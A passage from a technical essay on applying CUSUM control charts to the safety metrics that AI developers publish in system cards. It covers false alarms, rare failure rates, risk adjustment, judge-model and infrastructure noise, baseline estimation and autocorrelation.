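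Detection delays, like the times to a false alarm, vary widely around their averages. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, simulated Bernoulli charts for ageing electronic components. After the defect rate rose from 1% to 5%, one chart took an average of 68 tests to detect the change, but one run in twenty took more than 165. A chart with an average delay of seven months can therefore take well over a year to detect a change.

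Crowder suggests setting the limit so that the median time to an alarm when nothing has changed is longer than the whole monitoring programme. If the median equals the programme's length, there is still an even chance of a false alarm before the programme ends. In Crowder's example, 20 parts are tested every year for 20 years, and the chart's median is 390 tests. The simulated defect rate never changes, but the chart raises an alarm at test 334.

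A stricter approach is to fix the probability of any false alarm within a set period. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), a paper on a program for monitoring hospitals, uses a 5% risk over one year for a hospital with one operation a day. For a safety metric with monthly reports, a 5% risk over five years requires an in-control ARL of about 1,170 reports. A one-sided chart with *k* = 0.5 reaches that at *h* ≈ 5.2, so the stricter limit adds less than half a report to the delay in detecting a 1 SE shift.

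Anthropic's child safety figures rose from 12% to 16% over four models. If the published margins are 95% intervals and the first figure is the baseline, the four results are 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.3 standard errors above it. A CUSUM chart with *k* = 0.5 would then stand at about 1.3 after the fourth report, and it would need roughly five more reports like the last one to reach a threshold of 5.

### More prompts per report

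A developer that publishes only a few cards a year can detect smaller declines most directly by using more prompts for each card. With 16 times as many prompts, the standard error (SE) is a quarter as large. At 1,000 prompts, a rise from 2% to 2.11% is a shift of 0.25 SE, and a chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 takes 142 reports to detect it. At 16,000 prompts, the same rise is a full SE, and the chart detects it in about 10 reports. If reports are monthly, the delay falls from almost twelve years to less than one year.

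Larger reports save calendar time but don't reduce testing costs. Ten reports of 16,000 prompts contain 160,000 prompts, while 142 reports of 1,000 contain 142,000. The design with larger reports uses more prompts partly because it also allows 16 times as many prompts between false alarms. A developer with a fixed budget can test a few prompts every day or many once a month. The total number of prompts matters more than how she divides them if the decline is small, but frequent testing is better for a large decline because the alarm can go off before the end of the month.

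Only independent prompts reduce the error in this way. Sixteen paraphrases of one request may all fail together, and would then provide little more information than the original request alone.

### Rates near zero and reports of unequal size

The standard tables assume a symmetrical normal distribution, but counts of rare failures are skewed. An unchanged model with a 2% failure rate is more likely to have a very high count than a very low one, because the count can't fall below zero but can rise far above its average. False alarms are therefore more frequent than the tables indicate. For reports of 1,000 prompts at a 2% baseline, Siegmund's approximation, adjusted for this skew, gives a chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 an in-control ARL of about 660 reports, instead of the tabulated 931.

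The error becomes much larger at lower rates. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), an international standard for quality control, gives the textbook figure of one false alarm in 741 observations for a one-sided three-sigma limit. Suppose the baseline is 0.1% and each report has 1,000 prompts, so an unchanged model fails once per report on average. The three-sigma limit is then just below four failures. The exact probability of four or more is 1.9%, or about one false alarm in 53 reports. Saccucci and colleagues also warn that the Shewhart chart for proportions is ineffective when the rate is small.

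The same problem occurs near 100%, because a refusal rate of 99.9% is a failure rate of 0.1%. The exact scores in the Bernoulli CUSUM avoid it because they come from the real probabilities of passing and failing. The analyst still has to calculate the limit from those probabilities instead of taking it from a table for normally distributed data.

When failures are very rare, the chart amounts to a simple counting rule. In another of Crowder's examples, the baseline is 1% and the analyst wants to detect a rise to about 6%. After scaling, each failure adds 0.96, each pass subtracts 0.04 and the limit is 1. The first failure lifts the total from zero to 0.96, and 24 passes bring it back to zero, so the chart gives an alarm only if two failures occur within 25 consecutive items. In Crowder's simulations, the median time to a false alarm was about 410 items, and the median time to detect the rise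 was about 30.

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) notes that the total in such a chart can take only certain values, so an analyst generally can't hit a target in-control ARL exactly. Each chart compared in that paper has the smallest available ARL above 500.

A baseline of exactly zero doesn't work, because the score for a failure would be the logarithm of a number divided by zero, and the first failure would always raise an alarm. To monitor a metric reported as 0.0%, such as Astra's destructive actions, an analyst would have to use a small rate she considers acceptable, say 0.1%, as the baseline.

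Exact likelihood scores also account for differences in report size. Suppose one report has 250 prompts, another has 4,000, and both show a 2% failure rate. On the chart based on standard errors, each has *z* = 0 and lowers the total by 0.5, even though the second contains 16 times as much evidence that nothing has changed. The likelihood scores lower the total by 0.14 for the small report and 2.20 for the large one. The analyst needs the number of prompts in each report to calculate these scores.

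### Allowing for harder cases

A failure rate can also rise because the test has become harder. Suppose a model fails 1% of easy prompts and 11% of hard ones. A test with 900 easy and 100 hard prompts produces 20 failures on average, or 2%. With 800 easy and 200 hard prompts, the average is 30 failures, or 3%. Three reports with the harder mix would push the Bernoulli chart past 5, even though the model hasn't changed.

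Surgeons face this problem because some of them operate on much sicker patients than others. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved it by giving each patient a separate baseline. A statistical model estimates the patient's risk of death, *p*, before the operation. The chart then looks for a doubling of the odds of death, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and adds

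- ln(2 / (1 + *p*)) if the patient dies,
- ln(1 / (1 + *p*)) if the patient survives.

The data came from 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998. Within 30 days of surgery, 461 of the patients had died. Steiner and colleagues used the first two years, with 2,218 operations, to relate the risk of death to the Parsonnet score, which combines factors such as age, blood pressure and kidney function. The estimated risk ranged from 2.5% for patients with a score of zero to 86% for the patient with the highest score. (The paper prints the coefficient of the Parsonnet score as 0.77, but only 0.077 reproduces these risks.)

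The death of a patient with a score of zero adds 0.67 to the chart, and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with a score of 50, whose risk of death is about 54%, death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. Surgeons therefore get less blame for losing high-risk patients and more credit for saving them.

Adjusting for patients' risks changed the conclusion in both of the paper's examples. Trainee surgeons had a mortality rate of 2.5%, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that they were doing better than their colleagues. But they did the simpler operations, and a senior surgeon took over when an operation went badly. The adjusted chart showed that they were doing about as well as expected. An unadjusted chart also suggested that one experienced surgeon had become worse by the end of 1994, but the adjusted chart gave no such alarm.

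Steiner and colleagues set the limit at 4.5, which gave an in-control ARL of about 9,600 patients, or around nine years at that centre. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would detect the change after 215 patients on average. A simpler chart, which adds up observed minus expected deaths, took 485 patients with the same in-control ARL. This chart also corrects for risk but doesn't weight the evidence by the likelihood ratio.

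ISO compares the principle to golf, where par differs from hole to hole but a player can still add up how far each score was above or below it. On a safety test, the "par" for a prompt could come from the baseline failure rate in its category or language. In the example with easy and hard prompts, a chart designed to detect a 25% rise in the odds of failure would fall by 0.73 for the harder test, because 30 failures is the number expected from an unchanged model. The analyst would need the number of prompts and failures in each group, not just the overall rate.

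The correction depends on accurate risk estimates. Steiner and colleagues note that the Parsonnet score leaves out the technical difficulty of an operation, partly because surgeons could exaggerate it, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. A developer that rated the difficulty of its own prompts after seeing the results could exaggerate it in the same way.

### Hundreds of charts at once

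An analyst who monitors 25 metrics for each of eight developers has 200 charts. If each chart has an in-control ARL of 465 reports, as a two-sided chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 does, the 200 charts together give an average of 200/465, or 0.43, false alarms per reporting period. That is one false alarm every 2.3 periods, or about five a year with monthly reports.

This average holds even if the metrics are correlated, but the false alarms then tend to cluster, because one unusual batch of prompts or one lenient grader can push up several charts together. Saccucci and colleagues report that the chemical company DuPont ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day. If each had an in-control ARL of 465 daily updates, they would have produced over 200 false alarms a day on average.

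Five false alarms a year may be tolerable if there are enough real ones too. If ten of the 200 metrics had worsened by 1 SE at the start of the year, most of those ten would raise an alarm within about a year, and perhaps a third or more of all alarms would be false, whereas all of them would be false if no metric had worsened. Unless there are well over five alarms, the analyst can't tell from their number alone which case she is in.

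The simplest remedy is to raise the limit on every chart. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), which applies a separate chart to each participant in a rating network, notes that CUSUM remains optimal when many charts run under a union rule, where an alarm on any one chart counts. The following table shows the trade-off of using higher limits for 200 two-sided charts with *k* = 0.5. The values below the first row come from Siegmund's approximation.

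| Reporting periods between false alarms, all charts together | In-control ARL of each chart | *h* | Delay for a 1 SE shift (reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 465 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 6.6 | 13.6 |
| 60 | 12,000 | 8.2 | 16.8 |
| 465 | 93,000 | 10.3 | 20.9 |

With monthly reports, the second row allows one false alarm a year across all 200 charts and adds about three months to the delay. Making false alarms as rare across 200 charts as they were on one roughly doubles the delay, to 21 months. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of charts, but 21 months may be longer than the product life of the monitored models.

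With one-sided charts, the analyst can lower *h* by about 0.7 at the same false-alarm rate and so detect a 1 SE shift 1.4 reports sooner.

She can also choose a few important metrics before she sees the results. Ten charts with an in-control ARL of 465 give one false alarm every 46 periods, and the delay on those ten stays at 10.4 reports. But she will miss a decline in any of the other 190 metrics.

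Combining metrics makes a broad decline easier to detect. Suppose a developer publishes 25 independent metrics and all of them worsen by 1 SE. Their average worsens by the same amount, but its SE is a fifth as large. The average therefore shifts by 5 of its own SEs, and one or two reports are usually enough to detect that. If only one metric worsens by 1 SE, the average shifts by just 0.2 of its SE. A standard chart of the average would need well over 142 reports to detect that shift, compared with about 10 on the metric's own chart. An analyst who is unsure which kind of decline to expect can run a combined chart for each developer alongside the separate ones, which adds eight charts.

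Another option is to keep the same limits and check each alarm with new data. For the 2% metric, a one-sided 5% test on 10,000 fresh prompts would dismiss 19 out of 20 false alarms, so a false alarm would survive only about once in 46 periods. If the true rate had risen to 2.5%, the test would confirm the rise about 96% of the time. Running the test would take much less time than the ten-report delay that comes with the strictest limit in the table. Someone would have to run the new prompts on the same model, which an outsider with access could do if the developer had published enough of the test to repeat it.

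## When the size of the noise is not known

The charts so far have used one formula for the standard error (SE), √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and have treated the baseline as known. The formula is right when every report uses fresh, independent prompts and nothing else varies. In practice, the true noise may be larger or smaller than the formula gives. Assuming too small an SE causes many false alarms, while assuming too large an SE can delay the detection of drift for years.

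### Prompts and random outputs

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test result into two parts:

total variance = variance between prompts + variance within prompts.

Variance between prompts arises because some prompts cause more failures than others. Variance within a prompt arises because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. With one pass-or-fail answer per prompt, the two variances always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the usual formula covers both.

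When a developer reuses the same prompts, the noise between runs depends on how failures are spread across them. A model that always fails the same 20 of 1,000 prompts has a failure rate of exactly 2% on every run, but if it has a 2% chance of failing each prompt, the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.44 points.

Real models lie somewhere in between. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated harmful requests with different random seeds and found that decisions to refuse flipped at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, while the formula gives at most 2.2 points for the benchmark's 500 tasks. Scores vary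 most on small tests. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-language model, reports three runs of each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on one test with 100 questions the average standard deviation was 3.1 points.

### The judge

On many safety tests another language model, the judge, decides whether an answer was harmful. The usual formula ignores any error the judge makes.

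In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured this error on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. Three judges scored 141 answers from four models. Differences in strictness between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, compared with 20.8% for differences between the test items. Another 16.7% came from disagreements about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the true noise was about two to three times the assumed noise.

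Changing only the wording of a judge model's instructions can change a safety metric substantially. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested one judge model with 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm, on answers to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the sampling error on 400 requests is only about 2 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by 2.1 points.

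Much of this variation disappears from a CUSUM chart if the developer keeps the same judge and the same instructions. A strict judge then raises the baseline and every later report by the same amount, so its effect cancels. In Messing's figures, this would remove the 43.8% and 12.4% shares, which together make up more than half of the variance.

The judge's reaction to each new model doesn't cancel. A judge may, for instance, be lenient towards a model that adds many warnings to its answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, writes the error variance of a comparison between models as

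σ²(model × item)/*n*(items) + σ²(model × judge)/*n*(judges) + smaller terms.

Adding test items shrinks the first term but not the judge term. Anand collected 350,000 judgments on general quality benchmarks, not safety tests. Using a single judge drawn from a panel of nine, differences smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0-to-5 scale could not be resolved, even with unlimited items. Asking the judge which of two answers was better nearly removed this error, but an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first.

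Noise that does not shrink as prompts are added weakens the case for very large tests. Suppose the judge's reaction to each new model adds a random error of 0.37 points (an invented figure) to the 2% metric. With 1,000 prompts, the total noise is √(0.44² + 0.37²), or about 0.58 points, which is 1.3 times the formula's SE. With 16,000 prompts, the formula's SE falls to 0.11 points, but the total noise falls only to 0.39 points, which is 3.5 times the formula's SE. A chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, scaled by the formula's SE, would then give a false alarm roughly every nine reports.

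A judge's own randomness is a smaller problem. In *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark for speech that mixes languages, three runs of the judge on identical answers disagreed on at most 0.5% of records. When the answers were also regenerated, the runs disagreed on 0.7% to 1.0%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and warns that stored responses may have hidden some of the variation. Anand had this problem when the service that relayed the calls at first returned a stored copy in 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

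### Software and hardware

When a model works as an agent, it runs programs on a computer, and the computer affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only the computing resources. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, removing strict resource limits raised the success rate by 6 points and reduced the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%. On SWE-bench, providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic notes that this variation is in addition to the 1 to 2 points that the usual confidence intervals span.

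These tests measured ability, but the setup can affect safety tests on agents too. The bias could favour the developer, because an agent whose computer crashes halfway through a task can't go on to make an unauthorised purchase. If the setup stayed the same, its bias would cancel out when results are compared over time, as a fixed judge's would, but some parts of the setup are hard to keep constant. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they did not measure the effect.

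### When the true noise is larger than assumed

Statisticians call variation beyond what the formula predicts overdispersion. Related prompts are a common cause. If a test has groups of *g* similar prompts, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the true SE is the formula's SE multiplied by

√(1 + (*g* − 1)ρ).

In Anthropic's test on influence operations, each scenario has ten conversations, so *g* is 10, and a correlation of only 0.08 between conversations in the same scenario would make the true SE 1.3 times the formula's. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software flaws, found a positive correlation between repeated attempts at the same flaw, and a model that allowed for this fitted the data far better.

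An analyst can see how a wrong SE affects a chart by restating *k* and *h* in units of the true noise. If the true noise is 1.3 times the assumed SE, a chart set to *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 effectively has *k* = 0.38 and *h* = 3.85, and Siegmund's formula gives an in-control ARL of about 143 reports instead of 938. The table shows other cases, and its last column gives the delay in detecting a shift as large as the true noise.

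| True noise as a multiple of the assumed SE | In-control ARL (reports) | Delay (reports) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 billion | 125 |
| 0.8 | 13,600 | 16 |
| 1 | 938 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 420 | 9 |
| 1.3 | 143 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 72 | 6 |
| 2 | 27 | 4 |

An analyst who knows that the multiple is 1.3 can use the larger SE. This restores the in-control ARL, but the chart takes about 16 reports instead of 10 to detect a rise from 2% to 2.44%. She can also replace the binomial distribution with one that has a separate parameter for the extra spread. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, a study of a mosquito-borne disease in Australia, tested a CUSUM based on the negative binomial distribution for this reason. That chart takes both the mean and the variance of the case counts from baseline data.

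If she doesn't know the multiple, she can estimate the noise from the series itself. Using the ordinary standard deviation of past reports is risky because any drift inflates it. A common alternative is to divide the average absolute difference between consecutive reports by 1.128. For the twelve invented reports used earlier, this gives 3.9 failures, compared with 4.4 from the formula.

Either way, a short series gives a poor estimate. A standard deviation estimated from 12 independent reports has a typical error of about 21%, and reducing that to 10% takes around 50 reports. The table shows that an error of about 20% can put the in-control ARL in the low hundreds or above 10,000, depending on the direction of the error. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic textbook example by Hawkins and Olwell in which using an estimated variance made the true ARL differ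 from the intended one by two orders of magnitude.

### When the prompts are the same each time

Many developers reuse their test prompts, which can make the true noise smaller than the formula predicts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts always cause a failure, 20 cause one half the time, and the rest never do. The average is 20 failures, or 2%. Only the 20 uncertain prompts vary between runs, so the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.2 failures, about half of the 4.4 that the formula gives.

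On a chart that uses the formula, a rise of 2.2 failures counts as half a standard error, which is no more than the allowance *k*. As the first row of the table above shows, the chart then gives practically no false alarms but takes an average of 125 reports to detect the rise. With the correct noise, it would take 10. A developer can therefore publish honest margins of error, computed in the standard way, that are twice as wide as the variation an unchanged model would show.

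*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, explains why both widths can be valid. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual interval suits generalized accuracy but is much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Messing quotes the opposite caution from OpenAI's system cards, that resampling only the attempts at each problem "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Such intervals are too tight for a statement about harmful requests in general, but they are right for checking whether the same model still behaves the same way on the same prompts.

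A new model is harder to judge, because it may improve on some prompts and get worse on others. Here the analyst needs paired differences. For each prompt she subtracts the old model's result from the new model's, then finds the SE of those differences. For models *A* and *B*,

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance is positive when both models tend to fail the same prompts, and it lowers the variance of the difference. Suppose the old model failed 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one failed 30, with 18 failures in common. The new model failed 12 prompts that the old one passed and passed 2 that the old one failed, a net rise of 10 failures. An unpaired comparison has an SE of √(19.6 + 29.1), or 7.0 failures, so the rise is 1.4 SE, below the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645. A paired comparison uses only the 14 prompts on which the models differ. Its SE is about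 √14, or 3.7 failures, so the rise is 2.7 SE, above the threshold.

Wang compared many pairs of models on tests of correctness and found that the paired SE was usually close to the SE of a single model, which is about 30% smaller than the unpaired SE. Also averaging several answers per prompt reduced the SE more than pairing did, because most of the remaining noise came from randomness in the outputs. On the coding test HumanEval, with 164 problems, pairing cut the SE of a difference from 6% to 4%, and adding averaging cut it to between 1% and 2%. Safety tests might behave differently because failures are rarer.

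Outsiders can't calculate paired differences from two percentages. They need the result for each prompt, or at least the number of prompts on which two models differed, and system cards generally give neither. A developer could publish those counts without revealing the prompts.

### How much data the baseline needs

A chart can also go wrong because its baseline is an estimate. If the true rate is 2% and the baseline is half an SE too low, at 1.78%, every later report looks half an SE worse than it is. With *k* = 0.5, this permanent shift cancels the allowance, and the in-control ARL falls from 938 reports to 38. If the baseline is half an SE too high, the in-control ARL rises above 100,000, but a real 1 SE shift takes 38 reports to detect instead of 10.

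Errors of this size are common. When the baseline is a single report of the same size as the later ones, it has a 31% chance of being at least half an SE too low. Averaging *m* reports divides the typical error by √*m*. The next table gives the in-control ARL, calculated with Siegmund's formula, when the estimated baseline is too high or too low by its typical error. About one baseline in three has a larger error.

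| Baseline reports | In-control ARL, baseline too low | In-control ARL, baseline too high |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 | 113,000 |
| 25 | 199 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 415 | 2,260 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 1,230 |

Jones-Farmer, Champ and Rigdon (2004), in *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters*, showed how to approximate the whole run-length distribution when the parameters are estimated. Later studies agree that these charts need a lot of baseline data. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found that estimation error substantially affects the ARL even with 1,000 baseline observations. According to *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016), different analysts would need "impractically large amounts" of baseline data to get similar false-alarm rates from their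 charts. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (2020) adds that this holds even when the shape of the distribution is known. The lowest figure comes from *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which recommends at least 100 baseline samples for a chart designed for short production runs.

At one report a month, collecting 100 baseline reports would take more than eight years. Sampling error in safety metrics depends on the number of prompts, so a developer could get the same sampling precision sooner by running the baseline model on 100,000 prompts at once. But this would not average out any bias in how the judge scores that particular model, or show how much the setup varies from month to month.

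Another remedy is a higher alarm limit. Gandy and Kvaløy show that choosing *h* to make the average ARL equal the target, where the average is over all the baselines that chance might have produced, lowers the limit instead. This happens because a few baselines that are much too high have enormous ARLs and pull up the average. Analysts with a low baseline then get even more false alarms.

Gandy and Kvaløy instead choose a limit that achieves the target ARL with a set probability, such as 90%. They find it with a bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the baseline data to see how far the estimate could be off. In a rough calculation with Siegmund's formula, an analyst with 25 baseline reports who wants 90% confidence in an ARL of at least 938 has to raise *h* from 5 to about 8.6, which increases the delay for a 1 SE shift from 10 reports to between 17 and 18. With 100 baseline reports, *h*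 is about 6.3 and the delay is 13 reports.

*Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts* found that an EWMA chart does not closely match CUSUM when the baseline is an estimate, so switching to EWMA does not avoid the problem of not knowing the size of the noise.

### Charts that learn the baseline as they run

The statistician Douglas Hawkins proposed a way to do without a separate baseline period in 1987. The self-starting CUSUM compares each report with all the reports before it. If *x̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the first *n* − 1 reports, report *n* scores

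*T*ₙ = √((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (*x*ₙ − *x̄*)/*s*.

The square root allows for the error in *x̄*. When nothing has changed and the data are normal, *T* follows Student's *t* distribution, which has wider tails than the normal curve because *s* is also an estimate. The analyst converts *T* to the *z* value with the same probability and enters it in an ordinary CUSUM. The first two reports are used only to estimate the mean and standard deviation, so scoring starts with the third.

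In the invented series, the first three reports had 23, 15 and 22 failures. The mean of the first two is 19 and their standard deviation is 5.7, so the third report has *T* = 0.43. With so little data the *t* distribution is very wide, so this *T* corresponds to a *z* of only 0.33.

The method solves the false-alarm problem on average. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (Lombard, 2019) notes that the in-control ARL is exactly the same as if the baseline were known. Other statisticians have objected that the chart still depends on its first readings, so two analysts who use the same method may get different ARLs. *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts* (Bourazas, 2024) compares Hawkins's type of chart with a Bayesian alternative that also lets an analyst include prior knowledge.

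For slow drift, the self-starting chart has a more serious weakness, because it treats every past report as part of the baseline. After a decline begins, each bad report raises the mean that later reports have to exceed. In the invented series, just four reports came before the change, so the self-starting chart is only at about 1.4 by the twelfth report, when the chart with a known baseline raised its alarm.

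The formula determines how much history the chart needs. Suppose *m* good reports come before a step of 1 SE. Ignoring random noise, and taking *s* as correct, the *r*th report after the step scores about *m*/(*m* + *r*). Once *r* exceeds *m*, this score is below *k* = 0.5 and the total begins to fall. The highest total it can reach is about 0.19*m*, so *m* has to be at least 26 for the chart to reach a limit of 5. With 50 good reports, the alarm comes 13 reports after the step, compared with 10 for a known baseline. A developer publishing monthly cards would therefore need more than two years of stable results before the chart could be relied on to detect a 1 SE decline. If the chart misses the decline early on, the baseline moves toward the worse level.

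A steady trend is easier to detect, because the gap between the latest report and the average of the earlier ones keeps growing, though at half the rate of the trend itself. If a metric worsens by 0.1 SE per report from the beginning, then without noise the alarm comes at report 25 instead of report 15, when the metric is 2.5 SE worse instead of 1.5. The alarm comes even later if the trend also inflates *s*. An analyst who suspects that a decline began before she started monitoring would do better with a fixed baseline from an older model.

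### Who decides how wide the envelope is

The developer largely sets the noise in a self-reported metric by choosing how many prompts to run, whereas most statistical textbooks treat noise as a property of the process. Around a 2% baseline, the noise envelope extends from 0.2% to 3.8% with 250 prompts, from 1.1% to 2.9% with 1,000, and from 1.6% to 2.4% with 4,000. A chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 detects a rise to 2.5% after about 30, 9 and 3 reports respectively. A developer could therefore delay the alarm by about 21 reports by cutting the test from 1,000 prompts to 250, even if every figure it published was accurate.

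The margins of error in Anthropic's September card differ enough between models to affect whether a rise would stand out, whatever the reason for the difference. A half-point rise in harmful compliance would have been about three times the ±0.16 margin for Opus 5 but well inside the ±0.73 margin for Fable 5.1. An auditor could limit a developer's freedom over the size of the margin by setting a minimum number of prompts, as long as paraphrases of the same request did not count separately.

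## When one result depends on the last

The charts so far assume that the random error in each report is independent of the others, so an unlucky result this month doesn't help predict next month's. Safety results rarely meet that assumption. Developers often build a release on an earlier model or reuse much of its training data, so an odd weakness on one kind of request can survive into the next two or three releases. A training fix carries over in the same way and makes several results in a row look good. A judge that is lenient towards one model's style of answer can also be lenient towards the next model, which often has a similar style.

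Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, give a general reason why one result can depend on the last. If someone measures again before a disturbance has faded, it affects both measurements. A permanent effect, such as that of a fixed set of prompts, cancels out, so the dependence comes from effects that last for several reports and then disappear.

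Shewhart, who invented the control chart, overlooked the dependence between neighbouring measurements when he analysed 204 measurements of electrical resistance in his 1931 book. He averaged them in groups of four, and eight of the 51 averages fell outside his limits. Wieringa (1998) reanalysed the measurements in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data* and came to different conclusions after allowing for the dependence.

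### How dependence adds to the noise

Autocorrelation is the dependence of a result on the results before it. The simplest model is first-order autocorrelation, also called AR(1):

*z*ₜ = φ*z*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ,

where *e* is fresh random error and φ lies between −1 and 1. With φ = 0.5, half of a report's deviation from the baseline carries over to the next report, a quarter to the one after that, and so on. The correlation between two reports *j* steps apart is φ to the power *j*.

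Positive autocorrelation does most of its damage when an analyst adds reports up, because errors in the same direction no longer cancel. If each *z* has a variance of 1, the variance of a long sum of *m* reports is approximately

*m* × (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + 2φ³ + …) = *m* × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

The 1 in the bracket is each report's own variance, and the other terms come from pairs of reports one step apart, two steps apart and so on. At φ = 0.5 the bracket is 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3, so the sum's typical error is √3, or about 1.7, times what it would be for independent reports.

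The eight reports that were each 1 SE above the baseline together scored 2.8 when treated as independent. At φ = 0.5, the variance of their sum is about 2.5 times as large, slightly less than the factor of 3 for a long series, so the score drops to 1.8. Chance alone produces a score that high about four times in a hundred, compared with the twice in a thousand calculated under independence.

In practice only part of the noise persists, because the sampling error on fresh prompts is new each time. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) models this as an autocorrelated process plus additional random error. Suppose the judge's reaction to each model adds 0.37 points of error to the 2% metric, as in the earlier example, and this part carries over with φ = 0.8. The correlation between neighbouring results is then about 0.33 with 1,000 prompts per report and rises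 to about 0.73 with 16,000, because the persistent part makes up most of the remaining noise.

### How far the in-control ARL falls

Johnson and Bagshaw worked out the effect on CUSUM in 1974. Chin (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, summarises their result, and Byrd (1980), in *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures*, goes through the derivation. Over many reports, the running sum behaves like a continuous random motion whose variance per report is σ² = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The in-control ARL is then roughly

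*h*²/σ² when *k* = 0, and

σ²/(2*k*²) × (exp(2*kh*/σ²) − 2*kh*/σ² − 1) when *k* is positive.

Without an allowance, φ = 0.5 cuts the ARL to a third. With an allowance, the ARL falls much more steeply because the variance appears inside an exponential. For *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the formula gives 285 reports at φ = 0 and only 16 at φ = 0.5. Both figures are too low because the formula doesn't account for *C* jumping past the limit (the tabulated value for independent reports is 931). A rough correction for the jumps gives about 100 reports at φ = 0.5, which still means about nine times as many false alarms as with independent reports.

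Mousavi and Reynolds give more exact figures for the Bernoulli CUSUM, which scores one pass or failure at a time. They calculated the in-control ARL when each result depends on the previous one, using a chart with a 1% baseline designed to detect a rise to 2.5%.

| Correlation between neighbouring results | Chance of a failure right after a failure | In-control ARL (results) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 29,249 |
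| 0.05 | 6.0% | 18,465 |
| 0.10 | 10.9% | 12,661 |
| 0.20 | 20.8% | 6,988 |
| 0.50 | 50.5% | 2,271 |

If 1% of results are failures, even a correlation of 0.05 between consecutive results makes a failure about six times as likely right after another failure. A safety test that runs related prompts one after another could easily have that much correlation.

A Shewhart chart that judges each result separately doesn't have this problem. Wieringa cites a proof by Schmid that, if the limits are based on the true standard deviation of single results, autocorrelation makes the in-control ARL longer than it is for independent data. The extra false alarms come from adding results up. (The Shewhart chart that Mousavi and Reynolds tested did get many more false alarms, but it counts failures in groups of 100, which is also adding up.)

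Autocorrelation can also be negative. A developer might react to a bad result by making the next model very cautious, then relax it when users complain about needless refusals. Bad and good reports would then tend to alternate and cancel. At φ = −0.5, the variance of a long sum is a third of what it would be for independent reports, and a chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 almost never gives a false alarm. The analyst could lower *h* to about 2.5 and detect a 1 SE shift in four or five reports instead of ten. But if the developer stopped overcorrecting and the reports became independent, the in-control ARL at that lower limit would be only about 70 reports.

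### Wider limits and spaced reports

The most direct remedy is to raise *h*. Byrd reports that Bagshaw and Johnson showed the best *k* for autocorrelated data is still half the shift to be detected, so only *h* has to change. At φ = 0.5, a chart with *k* = 0.5 needs an *h* of about 11 to bring the in-control ARL back to 938 reports. Detecting a 1 SE shift then takes about 25 reports instead of 10, or a little over two years of monthly cards.

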